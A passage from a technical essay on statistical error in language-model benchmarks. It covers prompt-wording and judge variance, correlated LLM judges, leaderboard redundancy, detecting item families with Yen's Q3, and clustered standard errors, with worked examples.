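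Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each instruction on only 100 samples, and the most contradictory pair is an extreme case among the almost 20,000 pairs that 200 instructions form. Most of the models had no more than 15 billion parameters and date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models' scores may vary less between instructions. Still, the differences between instructions were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks.

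Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes such effects in the error bar. Suppose an evaluator gives one model $n$ items under each of $V$ instruction wordings, with $K$ attempts each time. Leaving out the terms for temperature (the randomness of a model's word choice), the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{word}}^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}\times\text{word}}^2}{nV}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}{nVK}$$

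The second term covers wordings that make the whole benchmark easier or harder, and it shrinks only with more wordings. The third covers wordings that help on some items and hurt on others. These effects average out as items are added.

Messing simulated ratings that depended on the wording, the judge and the temperature. With one randomly chosen setting of each, coverage of the naive 95% interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. The two-term formula for $\sigma_P^2$, with the variances from the simulation, predicts 48% and 5%. Using three wordings and including the variation between them in the standard error gave about 52% coverage. Also using three judges raised it to 84%, and three temperatures as well restored it to 95%. Messing set the three hidden variances to the same size to make the pattern clear, so real coverage may fall more slowly.

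Messing then tested real data from three tasks, using 45 combinations of wording, temperature and judge (or, for MMLU, the tested model).

| Task | How much too small the naive standard error was | Coverage, naive | Coverage, all factors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety of model answers | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning of texts, rated 1 to 5 | 41% | 49% | 93% |

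On MMLU, wording accounts for 0.5% of the variance of a single answer, which Messing calls negligible, yet the naive standard error is less than half the correct one. This is because differences between items make up most of a single answer's variance, and averaging over the benchmark divides their contribution by the number of items but does not reduce the contribution of wording.

The 0.5% in the published variance components corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points in the benchmark score. Another 1.5% comes from wordings that suit one model better than another. Together they give a standard deviation of 5.4 points for one model's score under one wording. The study's 200 questions contribute only about 2.4 points, so the full standard error is 5.9 points. A standard error based on the questions alone would be 59% below that, close to the 57% that Messing measured. With all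 14,079 MMLU questions, the questions would contribute about 0.3 points, but the wording would still contribute 5.4.

The estimate of 5.4 points is rough because it comes from five wordings and three models that are now old. Messing reports that wording had little effect on two of the models, so most of the variance probably comes from the third. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, which may resemble one another more than instructions by different people would. Messing therefore treats the estimates for wording as a lower bound.

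The 93% coverage for MMLU is high partly because the true value in this test was the average over the same 200 questions. The naive interval is wide enough to allow for a different choice of questions, but the questions never varied here, so the extra width covered much of the effect of wording. An interval for generalized accuracy would have no extra width, because it would also have to account for the choice of questions.

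None of the ten benchmarks that Messing surveyed included instruction wording in its reported uncertainty. Developers can exploit this omission by trying several settings and publishing the best result. If scores vary across pipeline settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score from ten independent settings would be 4.6 points too high on average.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

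In a fourth task of Messing's, judges chose between two answers, A and B. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose A in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%, depending on the wording and temperature. A benchmark that used only one of these judges would produce a precise number that depended mostly on the choice of judge, so Messing left the task out of the coverage test.

Judges in the safety task mostly agreed on the overall share of safe answers but not on which answers were safe. That disagreement accounted for 44% of the variance of a single verdict, more than any other component. Because it varies from answer to answer, its effect on the average shrinks as the benchmark grows, while the effect of a strict judge does not.

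Many evaluators take the majority verdict of a panel of judges from different companies, assuming that the judges' errors will cancel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

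The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kish's formula applies with judges in place of items:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted that the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

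The number of effective judges was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sentence datasets and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. Rewording the instruction or raising the temperature barely changed it, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More complex ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

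Ambiguous sentences explain part of the judges' correlation, but apparently not most of it. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so the most common label is not always clearly right. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same data. That estimate is probably somewhat high because it draws labels at random from the pooled answers, which removes the effect of any habits that particular people share.

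Judges from the same vendor were only slightly more correlated than judges from different vendors, by 0.047 on average. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different vendors. *JudgeSense* clusters by vendor, which assumes that different vendors' judges are independent. If those judges' errors are as correlated as in Kohli's data, the corrected standard errors are still too small.

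The number of effective judges measures how far a panel improves on a single judge for each item, and it can't be used to compute the floor under a benchmark score. The correlation measures errors relative to each judge's own average, so a leniency that all nine judges shared equally would not affect it. That leniency would still shift a benchmark average, and there is some sign of a shared leaning here. Where all nine judges were wrong, half of their errors were false reports of a contradiction, although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictions. Adding similar judges or more sentences would not remove that leaning.

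### Six scores that rank models alike

Developers often support a result by pointing out that the model also did well on other benchmarks. How much evidence this adds depends on what the benchmarks share. Suppose two benchmarks each have an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of the two scores has a standard error of 2.1 points if the errors are independent, but 3 points if the benchmarks share a generator and judge and their errors are identical. TMMLU+ and OpenTWBench, for example, draw largely on the same Taiwanese exams, so high scores on both are not fully independent evidence.

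Benchmarks can also overlap in what they measure. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed the scores of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averages six benchmarks. They wanted to know how many independent ways of ranking models the six scores contain. Their measure, the effective dimensionality (ED), uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the scores' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions:

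$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If all six directions have the same variance, ED is 6. If one direction accounts for all the variance, ED is 1. For six scores with equal variances and the same correlation $r$ between every pair, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{6}{1+5r^2}$$

which resembles Kish's formula, except that the correlation is squared. Sha and Zhao found an ED of 1.7, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7 between every pair.

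The actual correlations between benchmarks are uneven. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02. An average over the six benchmarks counts nearly the same ranking twice. IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, was the least replaceable. The winner depends partly on the weights, and a different model came first in 38% of trials with random weights.

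The ED depends on the models as well as the benchmarks, and ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 across seven subgroups of the leaderboard. Scores on MATH and on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, had a correlation of −0.64 in a selection of 188 models. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, mainly because larger models do better on both. Sha and Zhao recommend using the ED to find redundant benchmarks, not to count abilities.

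This redundancy is not sampling error, so 1.7 should not go into an error bar formula. A model's score on a benchmark is its true score plus an error, and a standard error describes only the error. Correlations between benchmarks across thousands of models of very different strength come mainly from differences in the true scores. Two benchmarks can rank all models identically and still have independent errors if different people wrote their items and different judges graded the answers. Averaging the two then makes the estimate more precise, as adding independent items would. Conversely, benchmarks on unrelated skills can have almost uncorrelated scores but share an error because the same lenient judge graded both.

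### A real general ability

Benchmarks may correlate because models differ in a general ability that helps with almost everything. The correlation would then reflect a real property of models rather than a defect in the benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give this view some support in *AI Cartography*. They compared six statistical descriptions of more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and adopted one with a general factor, which affects every item, and a separate factor for each benchmark.

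They then checked whether the general factor rises with model size at the same rate across architectures, contributors and types of post-training. On a scale where 1 means the slope is the same everywhere, the general factor scored 0.97, while ordinary benchmark scores reached only 0.53. A factor that rises this consistently with size is unlikely to be an artifact of how one set of questions was written.

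Anything that raises scores on all six benchmarks, including practice with multiple-choice formats, becomes part of the general factor. Larger models may also remember more leaked questions, in which case the effect of contamination would rise with size too. The steady slope does not separate these causes from ability.

Even if the general ability is real, agreement between benchmarks is evidence of that ability but little evidence of any particular skill. A model that leads on both BBH and MMLU-Pro is probably strong overall. But nearly any strong model does well on both, so the MMLU-Pro score is weak evidence that the model is especially good at the reasoning tasks in BBH.

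Hardy and colleagues also found that, under every description they tried, some items remained correlated after they had accounted for the factors. Item families produce this kind of dependence. The leaderboard's models form families too, as many are modified copies or mergers of a few originals. The 4,576 entries therefore carry less information than 4,576 independent models would, and a confidence interval for a correlation is too narrow if it treats them all as independent.

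### Building the same benchmark several times

To measure pipeline variance, evaluators need several independently built benchmarks of the same skill. With $k$ such benchmarks of $n$ items each, the variance of a model's average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{kn}$$

so each new pipeline lowers the floor. Suppose five teams each write 1,000 school mathematics problems, and a model scores 76%, 79%, 80%, 82% and 83%. The variance of the five scores is 7.5 squared points. The choice of items within each set accounts for 1.6, which leaves 5.9 for the pipelines, or a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The average of 80% has a standard error of $\sqrt{7.5/5}$, or 1.2 points. Pooling the 5,000 items and using the naive formula gives 0.6.

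Five benchmarks are enough to detect a large pipeline effect but not to measure it precisely. If pipeline effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of such scores runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, or 1.6 to 7.9 points in the example. The estimate will also be too low if the five teams use the same generating model or judge, because an error shared by all five benchmarks does not add to the differences between their scores.

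Few skills have two separately built test sets. GSM8K and Scale AI's GSM1k are one such pair, although contamination probably explains the largest gaps between models' scores on the two. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compares human-written questions from 12 datasets with new questions that language models wrote about the same passages. Averaged over the datasets, the two kinds of question ranked the tested models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation between the models' accuracies was lower, at 0.74.

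These figures temper the evidence of self-bias, since questions generated by several models mostly reproduced the ranking from the human questions. But the two pipelines were only partly independent. Both sets of questions used the same passages, and a language model had rewritten most of the human questions and supplied their wrong answer options. Evaluators also can't convert a correlation into a pipeline standard deviation in points. To calculate that, they need the differences between each model's two scores.

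Evaluators can measure the effects of instructions and judges without a new benchmark. Messing suggests a pilot with 30 items, three wordings and five attempts each, or 450 answers. In Messing's simulations, the variance estimated from three wordings is nearly right on average, but any one pilot can be far off. For the standard deviation between three wordings, the calculation used for the five benchmarks gives a 95% range from half the estimate to six times the estimate. An evaluator with a fixed number of answers should therefore try more wordings on fewer items, at least while the effect of wording is unknown.

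## Finding dependence when nobody labelled the sources

Correcting for item families requires knowing which items belong together, and many benchmarks don't provide this information. An evaluator then has to infer the families from the text of the items or from the results of many models. Both can mislead, because items with similar wording sometimes have nearly unrelated scores, and a grouping can explain the scores well even when it has nothing to do with shared sources.

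### Matching the text

The simplest search finds exact copies. A program converts each item to lower case, strips punctuation and extra spaces, sorts the answer options, and groups the items whose text is then identical. This produces almost no false matches, but it misses any copy in which even one word has changed.

To find near-copies, a program can divide the number of words that two items share by the number of distinct words in the pair. "Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils" and "Omar buys 5 boxes of 8 pens" share three of eleven words, an overlap of 0.27. If the program first replaces every name and number with a placeholder, the items share five of seven words, and the overlap rises to 0.71. This works well for template families, whose members differ mostly in names and numbers, but poorly for paraphrases, which may share hardly any words.

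Embeddings catch many paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Evaluators usually compare two lists $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two items' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The evaluator computes it for every pair of items and treats pairs above a cut-off as related. But embeddings depend strongly on topic, so two independent questions about the French Revolution may score higher than two variants of one template, one set in a bakery and the other in a garage.

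Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, use both the text of the items and models' results to shorten benchmarks. Their program goes through the items in order and drops any item whose embedding, or pattern of right and wrong answers across models, is too similar to an earlier item's. To calculate an error bar for the full set, an evaluator would also need to know how many items are in each group of similar items.

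### How the cut-off sets the number of unique items

The count of unique items can change greatly with the similarity cut-off. In AdvBench, loosening the cut-off raised the share of requests with a near-copy from 11% to about 89%. A looser cut-off finds more items that are really related, but it also lets in false matches. These multiply quickly as a test gets larger, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

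Take 1,000 items with no real families at all, which form 499,500 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 5,000 passes the cut-off by accident, an item has on average 0.2 false partners, and about 820 items still look unique. If one pair in 500 passes, the average item has two false partners and only about 135 look unique. (The calculation assumes that false matches strike pairs at random.)

The grouping step can make this worse. Many programs put items A and C in one family if both match B, even when A and C don't resemble each other. With two false partners per item, such chains would join about 800 of the 1,000 unrelated items into a single family. Requiring all members of a family to match each other prevents chains, but it also splits real families whose members differ a lot.

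No cut-off is right for all benchmarks, but an evaluator can check a given cut-off by reading a sample of pairs just above and just below it. If two defensible cut-offs give very different numbers of families, the evaluator should report an error bar for each.

### Local dependence and Yen's Q3

Designers of educational tests have dealt with this problem for decades, because reading tests ask several questions about one passage. They call such a group of questions a testlet. Their statistical models assume local independence, which means that a person's answers to different questions are independent once ability is accounted for. Questions about one passage often violate this assumption. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* cites two consequences from psychometrician Wendy Yen's work: ability estimates look more precise than they are, and estimates of how sharply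 an item separates strong from weak test-takers become biased.

Yen's statistic for detecting local dependence, Q3, needs no text at all. It needs a table of right and wrong answers from many test-takers, which in this case are language models. The evaluator first fits a model from item response theory, the branch of statistics that describes test results by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. The simplest, the Rasch model, is

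$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the chance that model $m$ solves item $i$, $\theta_m$ is the model's overall ability and $\beta_i$ is the easiness of the item. The evaluator then subtracts the predicted chance from each actual score, which leaves a residual $r_{mi}=s_{mi}-\hat p_{mi}$. Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation of their residuals across models:

$$Q_3(i,j)=\mathrm{corr}_m\,(r_{mi},\,r_{mj})$$

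Suppose a model's predicted chance of success is 80% on Anna's pencils and 80% on Omar's pens. If it fails both, both residuals are −0.8, and if it solves both, both are 0.2. Q3 is well above zero when the two results match across models more often than ability explains.

The effect of ability has to be removed first, because strong models solve most items and weak models solve few, which makes even unrelated items correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which fell to 0.48 after accounting for model size alone. Size is a crude measure of ability, so ability probably explains part of the remaining 0.48 too. Wang and colleagues correlate raw results, so some of the items they drop may just be good at separating strong models from weak ones.

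For independent items, the expected Q3 is slightly negative, about $-1/(n-1)$ with $n$ items, because the ability estimate comes from the same items. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, therefore set the cut-off relative to the average Q3, and found in simulations that 0.2 above the average is a reasonably stable choice. The rule worked well in *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the age-friendly cities and communities*, a study of a Swedish questionnaire. Its 23 questions form 253 pairs with an average residual correlation of −0.044, almost exactly the expected value. The cut-off was 0.156, and 22 pairs exceeded it, 21 of them within a single topic.

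The researchers then merged the 23 questions into nine testlets, one per topic. Scoring a testlet as a unit turns five questions about a passage, for example, into one item worth 0 to 5 points. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which treats university courses as items and grades as scores, merges each flagged pair and recalculates Q3 until no pair exceeds the cut-off. It also warns that a low Q3 can't guarantee independence. An item with a high Q3 isn't necessarily bad. In *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), two physics questions had a Q3 of 0.51 because they were chained, so a student's chance of answering one correctly depended on the other.

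### Tests on language models

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, say their study is the first to look for such correlations in the results of many language models. They used 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. For each prompt, they recorded how every model did, then measured how similar these records were from prompt to prompt. They then shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which preserves the model's average but breaks any link between prompts. By several measures, the real records were more similar than the shuffled ones or fell into clearer clusters.

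Shuffling also makes all prompts equally hard. Two unrelated prompts that every model solves have identical results in the real data and different ones after the shuffle. The test therefore detects ordinary differences in difficulty as well as local dependence, without distinguishing them. One of its measures, the average share of models that get the same result on two prompts, can't detect either, because it depends only on how many prompts each model solves, which shuffling doesn't change. The p-values of 0.52 to 0.60 for this measure are therefore uninformative.

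Ailem and colleagues also showed that the correlations could affect rankings. They clustered the prompts by their records, then either scored the models on one representative per cluster or weighted prompts according to their distance from the representative. Some models moved as many as five places. This is good evidence that rankings depend on the mix of prompts, though such a cluster may contain only the hardest prompts.

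Their other result, that 100,000 sets of random weights changed a model's accuracy by up to 10%, could occur even if the prompts were uncorrelated. Weights drawn this way act like a bootstrap that treats the prompts as independent. For a score near 50% on 1,200 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the most extreme of 100,000 draws would lie about 6 points above or below that score.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 itself, using data from thousands of models on a public leaderboard. The cut-offs in the table are relative to the average Q3, which was between 0.002 and 0.011.

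| Benchmark | Subject | Models | Items | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 4,635 | 627 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | school science | 3,747 | 839 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | likely continuations of a text | 3,467 | 5,600 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | what a pronoun refers to | 4,680 | 1,045 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3,775 | 1,306 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

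Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the flagged pairs probably share templates or topics. As with text similarity, the number of flagged pairs depends on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.30 removes between 70% and nearly all of them. A small share of pairs can also involve a large share of the items. With 627 items, flagging 2.1% of all pairs would give each item 13 partners on average.

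Some pairs may be flagged by chance. With $N$ independent models, Q3 for unrelated items has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$. For 14 models that is 0.27, so over a fifth of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20. For 4,000 models it is 0.016, and practically none would. But many of the 4,000 models are related. If they carry only as much information as 100 independent models, about 2.3% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance, which is more than Li and colleagues found on any benchmark. The 0.6% of pairs above 0.30 on TruthfulQA are harder to attribute to chance, which would produce only about 0.1% under the same assumption.

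In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a cause of dependence that a search for similar wording would miss. They fitted a Rasch model with an extra term to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 BBH items. The extra term places language models and items on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on nearby items than its ability and their easiness predict. Items that suit the same models therefore end up close together.

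Neighbouring items often had the same correct answer. The 250 items of the Navigation task split into a group of 145 whose answer is "No" and a group of 105 whose answer is "Yes". A model that leans towards "No" gains on the first group and loses on the second, whatever the questions are about. In a separate experiment with 18 models, this grouping was stronger when the evaluator scored the option labels (A, B, C) rather than the text of the options, so the scoring method contributes to the dependence.

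### Is similar text a sign of correlated scores?

Text similarity is much easier to compute than Q3, which requires results from hundreds of models, but there is little evidence that it can replace Q3. Ailem and colleagues compared the similarity of prompts' embeddings with the similarity of the models' results on them, and found a significant relationship only for a news summarization benchmark. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the text of the prompts did not explain the similarity in results, but the human annotators' explanations of why a model had gone wrong did help. For example, models failed several prompts on different subjects because they could not do the arithmetic.

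Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, compared three measures of text similarity directly with residual correlations. They used answers from 35,278 people to 36 statements about romantic relationships.

| Measure of text similarity | Rank correlation with residual correlations |
|---|---|
| BLEU, the overlap of word sequences | −0.10 |
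| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.06 |
| Ratings by a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.50 |

One pair of statements shows why counting words fails. Both have the form "I feel this when my partner does that", but one is about a partner who comes too close and the other is about a partner who is away too much. The language model rated them 16 out of 30 for similarity in structure but only 6 for similarity in meaning.

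The 0.50 probably overstates how well the language model detects dependence. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, but the statistical model included only one. The second trait therefore stayed in the residuals, and a language model can easily recognise which statements concern which trait. The cosine measure used word counts, so its 0.06 doesn't show how well neural embeddings would perform. The data also came from people rating their feelings, which is very different from language models solving problems. The study gives good reason to distrust word overlap as a measure of dependence, but weaker reason to trust a language model's ratings.

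For benchmarks, text matching works best for proposing families of items. It can find the variants of a template, but the correlation between their scores has to be estimated from the scores themselves.

### Across models or across items

Q3 and the intraclass correlation ρ are easy to confuse because both describe how far results on related items agree. Q3 measures this for one pair of items across many models, while ρ measures it for one model across many item families. Only ρ enters the error bar of a single model's score.

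The difference becomes clear if a model's score on item $i$ of family $f$ is split into parts:

$$s_{mfi}=\mu_m+b_f+c_{mf}+e_{mfi}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's average, $b_f$ is how easy the family is for all models, $c_{mf}$ is how much better this model does on the family than the other two parts predict, and $e_{mfi}$ is the rest. For one model, $b_f$ and $c_{mf}$ both vary from family to family, so both count towards ρ. Q3 removes the easiness of the items, and $b_f$ goes with it. If the variants of a template are equally hard, then approximately

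$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad Q_3=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

In the example of 1,000 items from 100 templates with ρ = 0.3, the variance between templates was 0.048 and the variance within them was 0.112. Suppose 0.030 of the 0.048 comes from difficulty that all models share. Q3 for two variants of a template is then $0.018/0.130$, or 0.14, which is below the usual cut-off. An evaluator who relied on Q3 would find no families, although the design effect is 3.7. If all the variance between templates came from shared difficulty, Q3 would be zero, but ρ could still be large.

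The opposite mistake is to put a correlation across models into Kish's formula. The average Q3 of 0.011 on TruthfulQA, with 627 items, would give a design effect of 7.9, but that number doesn't describe the uncertainty of any one model's score. (The effective dimensionality of a leaderboard also comes from correlations across models.)

The evaluator can still use results from many models to find the groups, then treat the groups as labels and estimate ρ from the scores of the model in question, using the analysis of variance described earlier. The groups should come from other models' results, because if the same scores are used for both steps, items that agree by chance end up in the same group and the estimate of ρ is too high.

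### A good fit without shared sources

Even a ρ from the right model can suggest families that don't exist. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, whose problems have no source labels. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and treated each cell as a source. Each simulated test used all the problems from 12 cells.

The formula seemed to work. With a ρ of 0.40 from a separate set of problems, it predicted that grouping would make the standard deviation of the score 3.14 times as large, and the measured ratio was 2.87. These ratios are the square roots of design effects of about 9.9 and 8.2. Widening the naive intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%. These results could be read as evidence that problems in the same cell share a source.

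Qiu then drew tests with a fixed mix of subjects and levels, and the naive intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. The extra variation had come entirely from the changing mix, because tests that drew mostly hard cells gave lower scores than tests that drew mostly easy ones. Qiu points out that the formula is an accounting identity, so it will fit any grouping that explains differences between scores.

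A grouping belongs in the error bar if its groups would change in another version of the benchmark. A new set of competition problems would cover the same subjects and levels, but a new set of template problems would have new templates. Qiu advises fixing the composition first and then estimating ρ for the labels that still vary.

The answer groups on the BBH map are like subjects and levels in this respect. New Navigation items would again have "Yes" and "No" as answers, and if the makers drew each item independently, the naive standard error would already include the chance variation in the proportions of the two answers. But no error bar computed from the original items would account for a deliberate change in those proportions. For example, a model that solves 90% of the "No" items and 50% of the "Yes" items scores 73% on the present 145 "No" and 105 "Yes" items, but would score 67% if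 the two counts were swapped.

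## Standard errors that allow for families, and where they fail

Once every item has a family label, an evaluator can calculate an error bar that allows for the families without first estimating ρ. The usual method comes from econometrics, where researchers have used it for decades and documented its failures. It fails mainly when there are few families or when one family is much larger than the rest, and both conditions are common in AI benchmarks.

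### Adding up deviations by family

The clustered standard error of a mean score is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_f T_f^2},\qquad T_f=\sum_i (s_{fi}-\bar s)$$

The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each item's score, adds these deviations within each family to get the total $T_f$, then squares the totals and sums the squares. Miller gives a nearly identical formula that starts from the naive standard error and adds the products of deviations for every pair of items in a family.

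Suppose a benchmark has four templates with three variants each, and a model solves 8 of the 12 items. The mean score is 2/3, so each right answer deviates from it by +1/3 and each wrong one by −2/3.

| Template | Scores | Total of deviations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 4 |

The squares sum to 6, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt6/12=0.204$, or 20.4 points. This is 1.5 times the 13.6 points from the naive formula, a design effect of 2.25. The clustered error is larger because the deviations within templates A, B and D add up, whereas they would mostly cancel if results within a template were unrelated.

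The formula allows any correlation inside a family, but it assumes that different families are independent and that the labels are right.

Economists usually trace the method to a 1986 paper by Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger. That year, Brent Moulton showed how badly group effects can distort the apparent precision of a regression. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for applied researchers by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), gives Moulton's correction for the simplest case, and it is the same formula as Kish's design effect.

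Economists later demonstrated the danger by assigning a fictitious law to randomly chosen US states and testing whether it affected earnings. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of such trials, but tests that ignored the grouping by state found one far more often. An evaluator can run the same check on a benchmark by randomly splitting the templates into two equal groups and testing whether the model does better on items from one group. With 1,000 items from 100 templates and ρ = 0.3, a test that ignores the grouping by template would report a significant difference about 31% of the time.

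### Resampling whole families

The cluster bootstrap estimates the standard error by simulation. In the example, a program draws four templates with replacement, keeps all three variants of each, and averages the scores. If it draws A, C, D and D, the average is 5 out of 12, or 42%. The standard deviation of these averages over thousands of draws is the standard error. When all families have the same size, this method agrees with the formula, so here the standard error would again be 20.4 points.

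Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average. It is more useful for a score with no simple formula, such as a median. When families differ in size, the resamples differ in size too, because one draw may include the largest family twice and another may leave it out. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that such resamples resemble the actual data poorly.

### Whether to cluster at all

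In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that whether to adjust the standard error depends on how the data were sampled, so correlated scores alone don't make the naive standard error wrong.

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 of GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 problems at random, and a model solves 80% of them. The naive formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which is correct for estimating the model's score on all 5,000 because the 500 are a simple random sample. (The true figure is slightly lower, since the sample is a tenth of the whole.) But the 500 problems still share 100 templates, about five to each, so with a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.3, the clustered formula would give 2.8 points. That figure is right for a claim about school mathematics in general, but more than 50% too large for a claim about the 5,000 problems.

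A researcher can't tell from the scores which of the two applies because, as Abadie and colleagues put it, the information about clustered sampling has to come from outside the sample. They reject the common view that researchers should always cluster their standard errors when it makes a difference because doing so does no harm.

The clustered formula also assumes that the families in the sample are a tiny share of all the families of interest. If an evaluator draws $k$ of $K$ families, with $m$ items from each, the variance is approximately

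$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

The first term shrinks as the sample includes more of the families, and disappears when it includes them all. Qiu measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, 10 of which had at least five tasks. Scores on five tasks from each of eight of those 10 repositories had a standard deviation 4% lower than scores on 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. A formula without the factor $1-k/K$ predicted that it would be 24% higher.

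Abadie and colleagues show how much clustering can overstate the standard error. Using census data on 2.6 million people, they estimated how much more people with some college education earn. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, the one clustered by state was 0.0269, and their corrected one was 0.0035. Clustering was too cautious because it allows for unseen states, and the data included every state. In simulations based on the same census, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true value 47% of the time, the corrected one 97% of the time, and the clustered one always. The ordinary interval failed because the chance of attending college also varied by state in the simulation. The correction is for comparisons between a treated and an untreated group, so it doesn't apply to a plain average score. But clustering is also too cautious for a benchmark that includes nearly all the families of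 interest, because there are few unseen families to allow for.

An evaluator making a claim about a model's mathematical ability needs the full clustered standard error, because a benchmark's templates are a negligible share of those that someone could write. If the claim is only about accuracy on the benchmark itself, and the evaluator ran all of it, the standard error is zero. If the evaluator ran only part of a fixed benchmark to save money, the standard error for accuracy on the whole benchmark is between zero and the full clustered value.

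For the broad claims, though, the sampling argument lacks a definite sampling process, because nobody draws templates at random. Abadie and colleagues prefer to define a finite population for this reason. MacKinnon and colleagues follow the older approach, which treats the data as one outcome of a hypothetical random process. An evaluator who clusters by template relies on the older approach and so makes an assumption about how templates come to be written. The naive formula requires a stronger assumption, that every item came about independently.

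### Seeds, templates and variants

Many benchmarks have several levels. GSM-Symbolic has original questions, templates based on them and variants of each template, and a model may attempt each variant several times. The evaluator should cluster at the highest level whose members were chosen independently and would be different in a new version of the benchmark. For GSM-Symbolic, that is the original question.

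Clustering by question also accounts for correlation between attempts at the same variant and between variants of the same template, because the formula allows any correlation within a question. Subjects and difficulty levels group questions together, but they are part of the benchmark's composition and are not clusters.

If the clustering level is too fine, the standard error is too small, and MacKinnon and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as the sample grows while the number of clusters stays the same. If the level is too coarse, the confidence interval is wider than necessary and less reliable. Some textbooks recommend the coarsest level available, but with 100 questions in five subjects, that leaves only five subject totals from which to estimate the variance. Statistical tests for choosing a level can miss real correlation, and an evaluator who then picks the finer level ends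 up overconfident.

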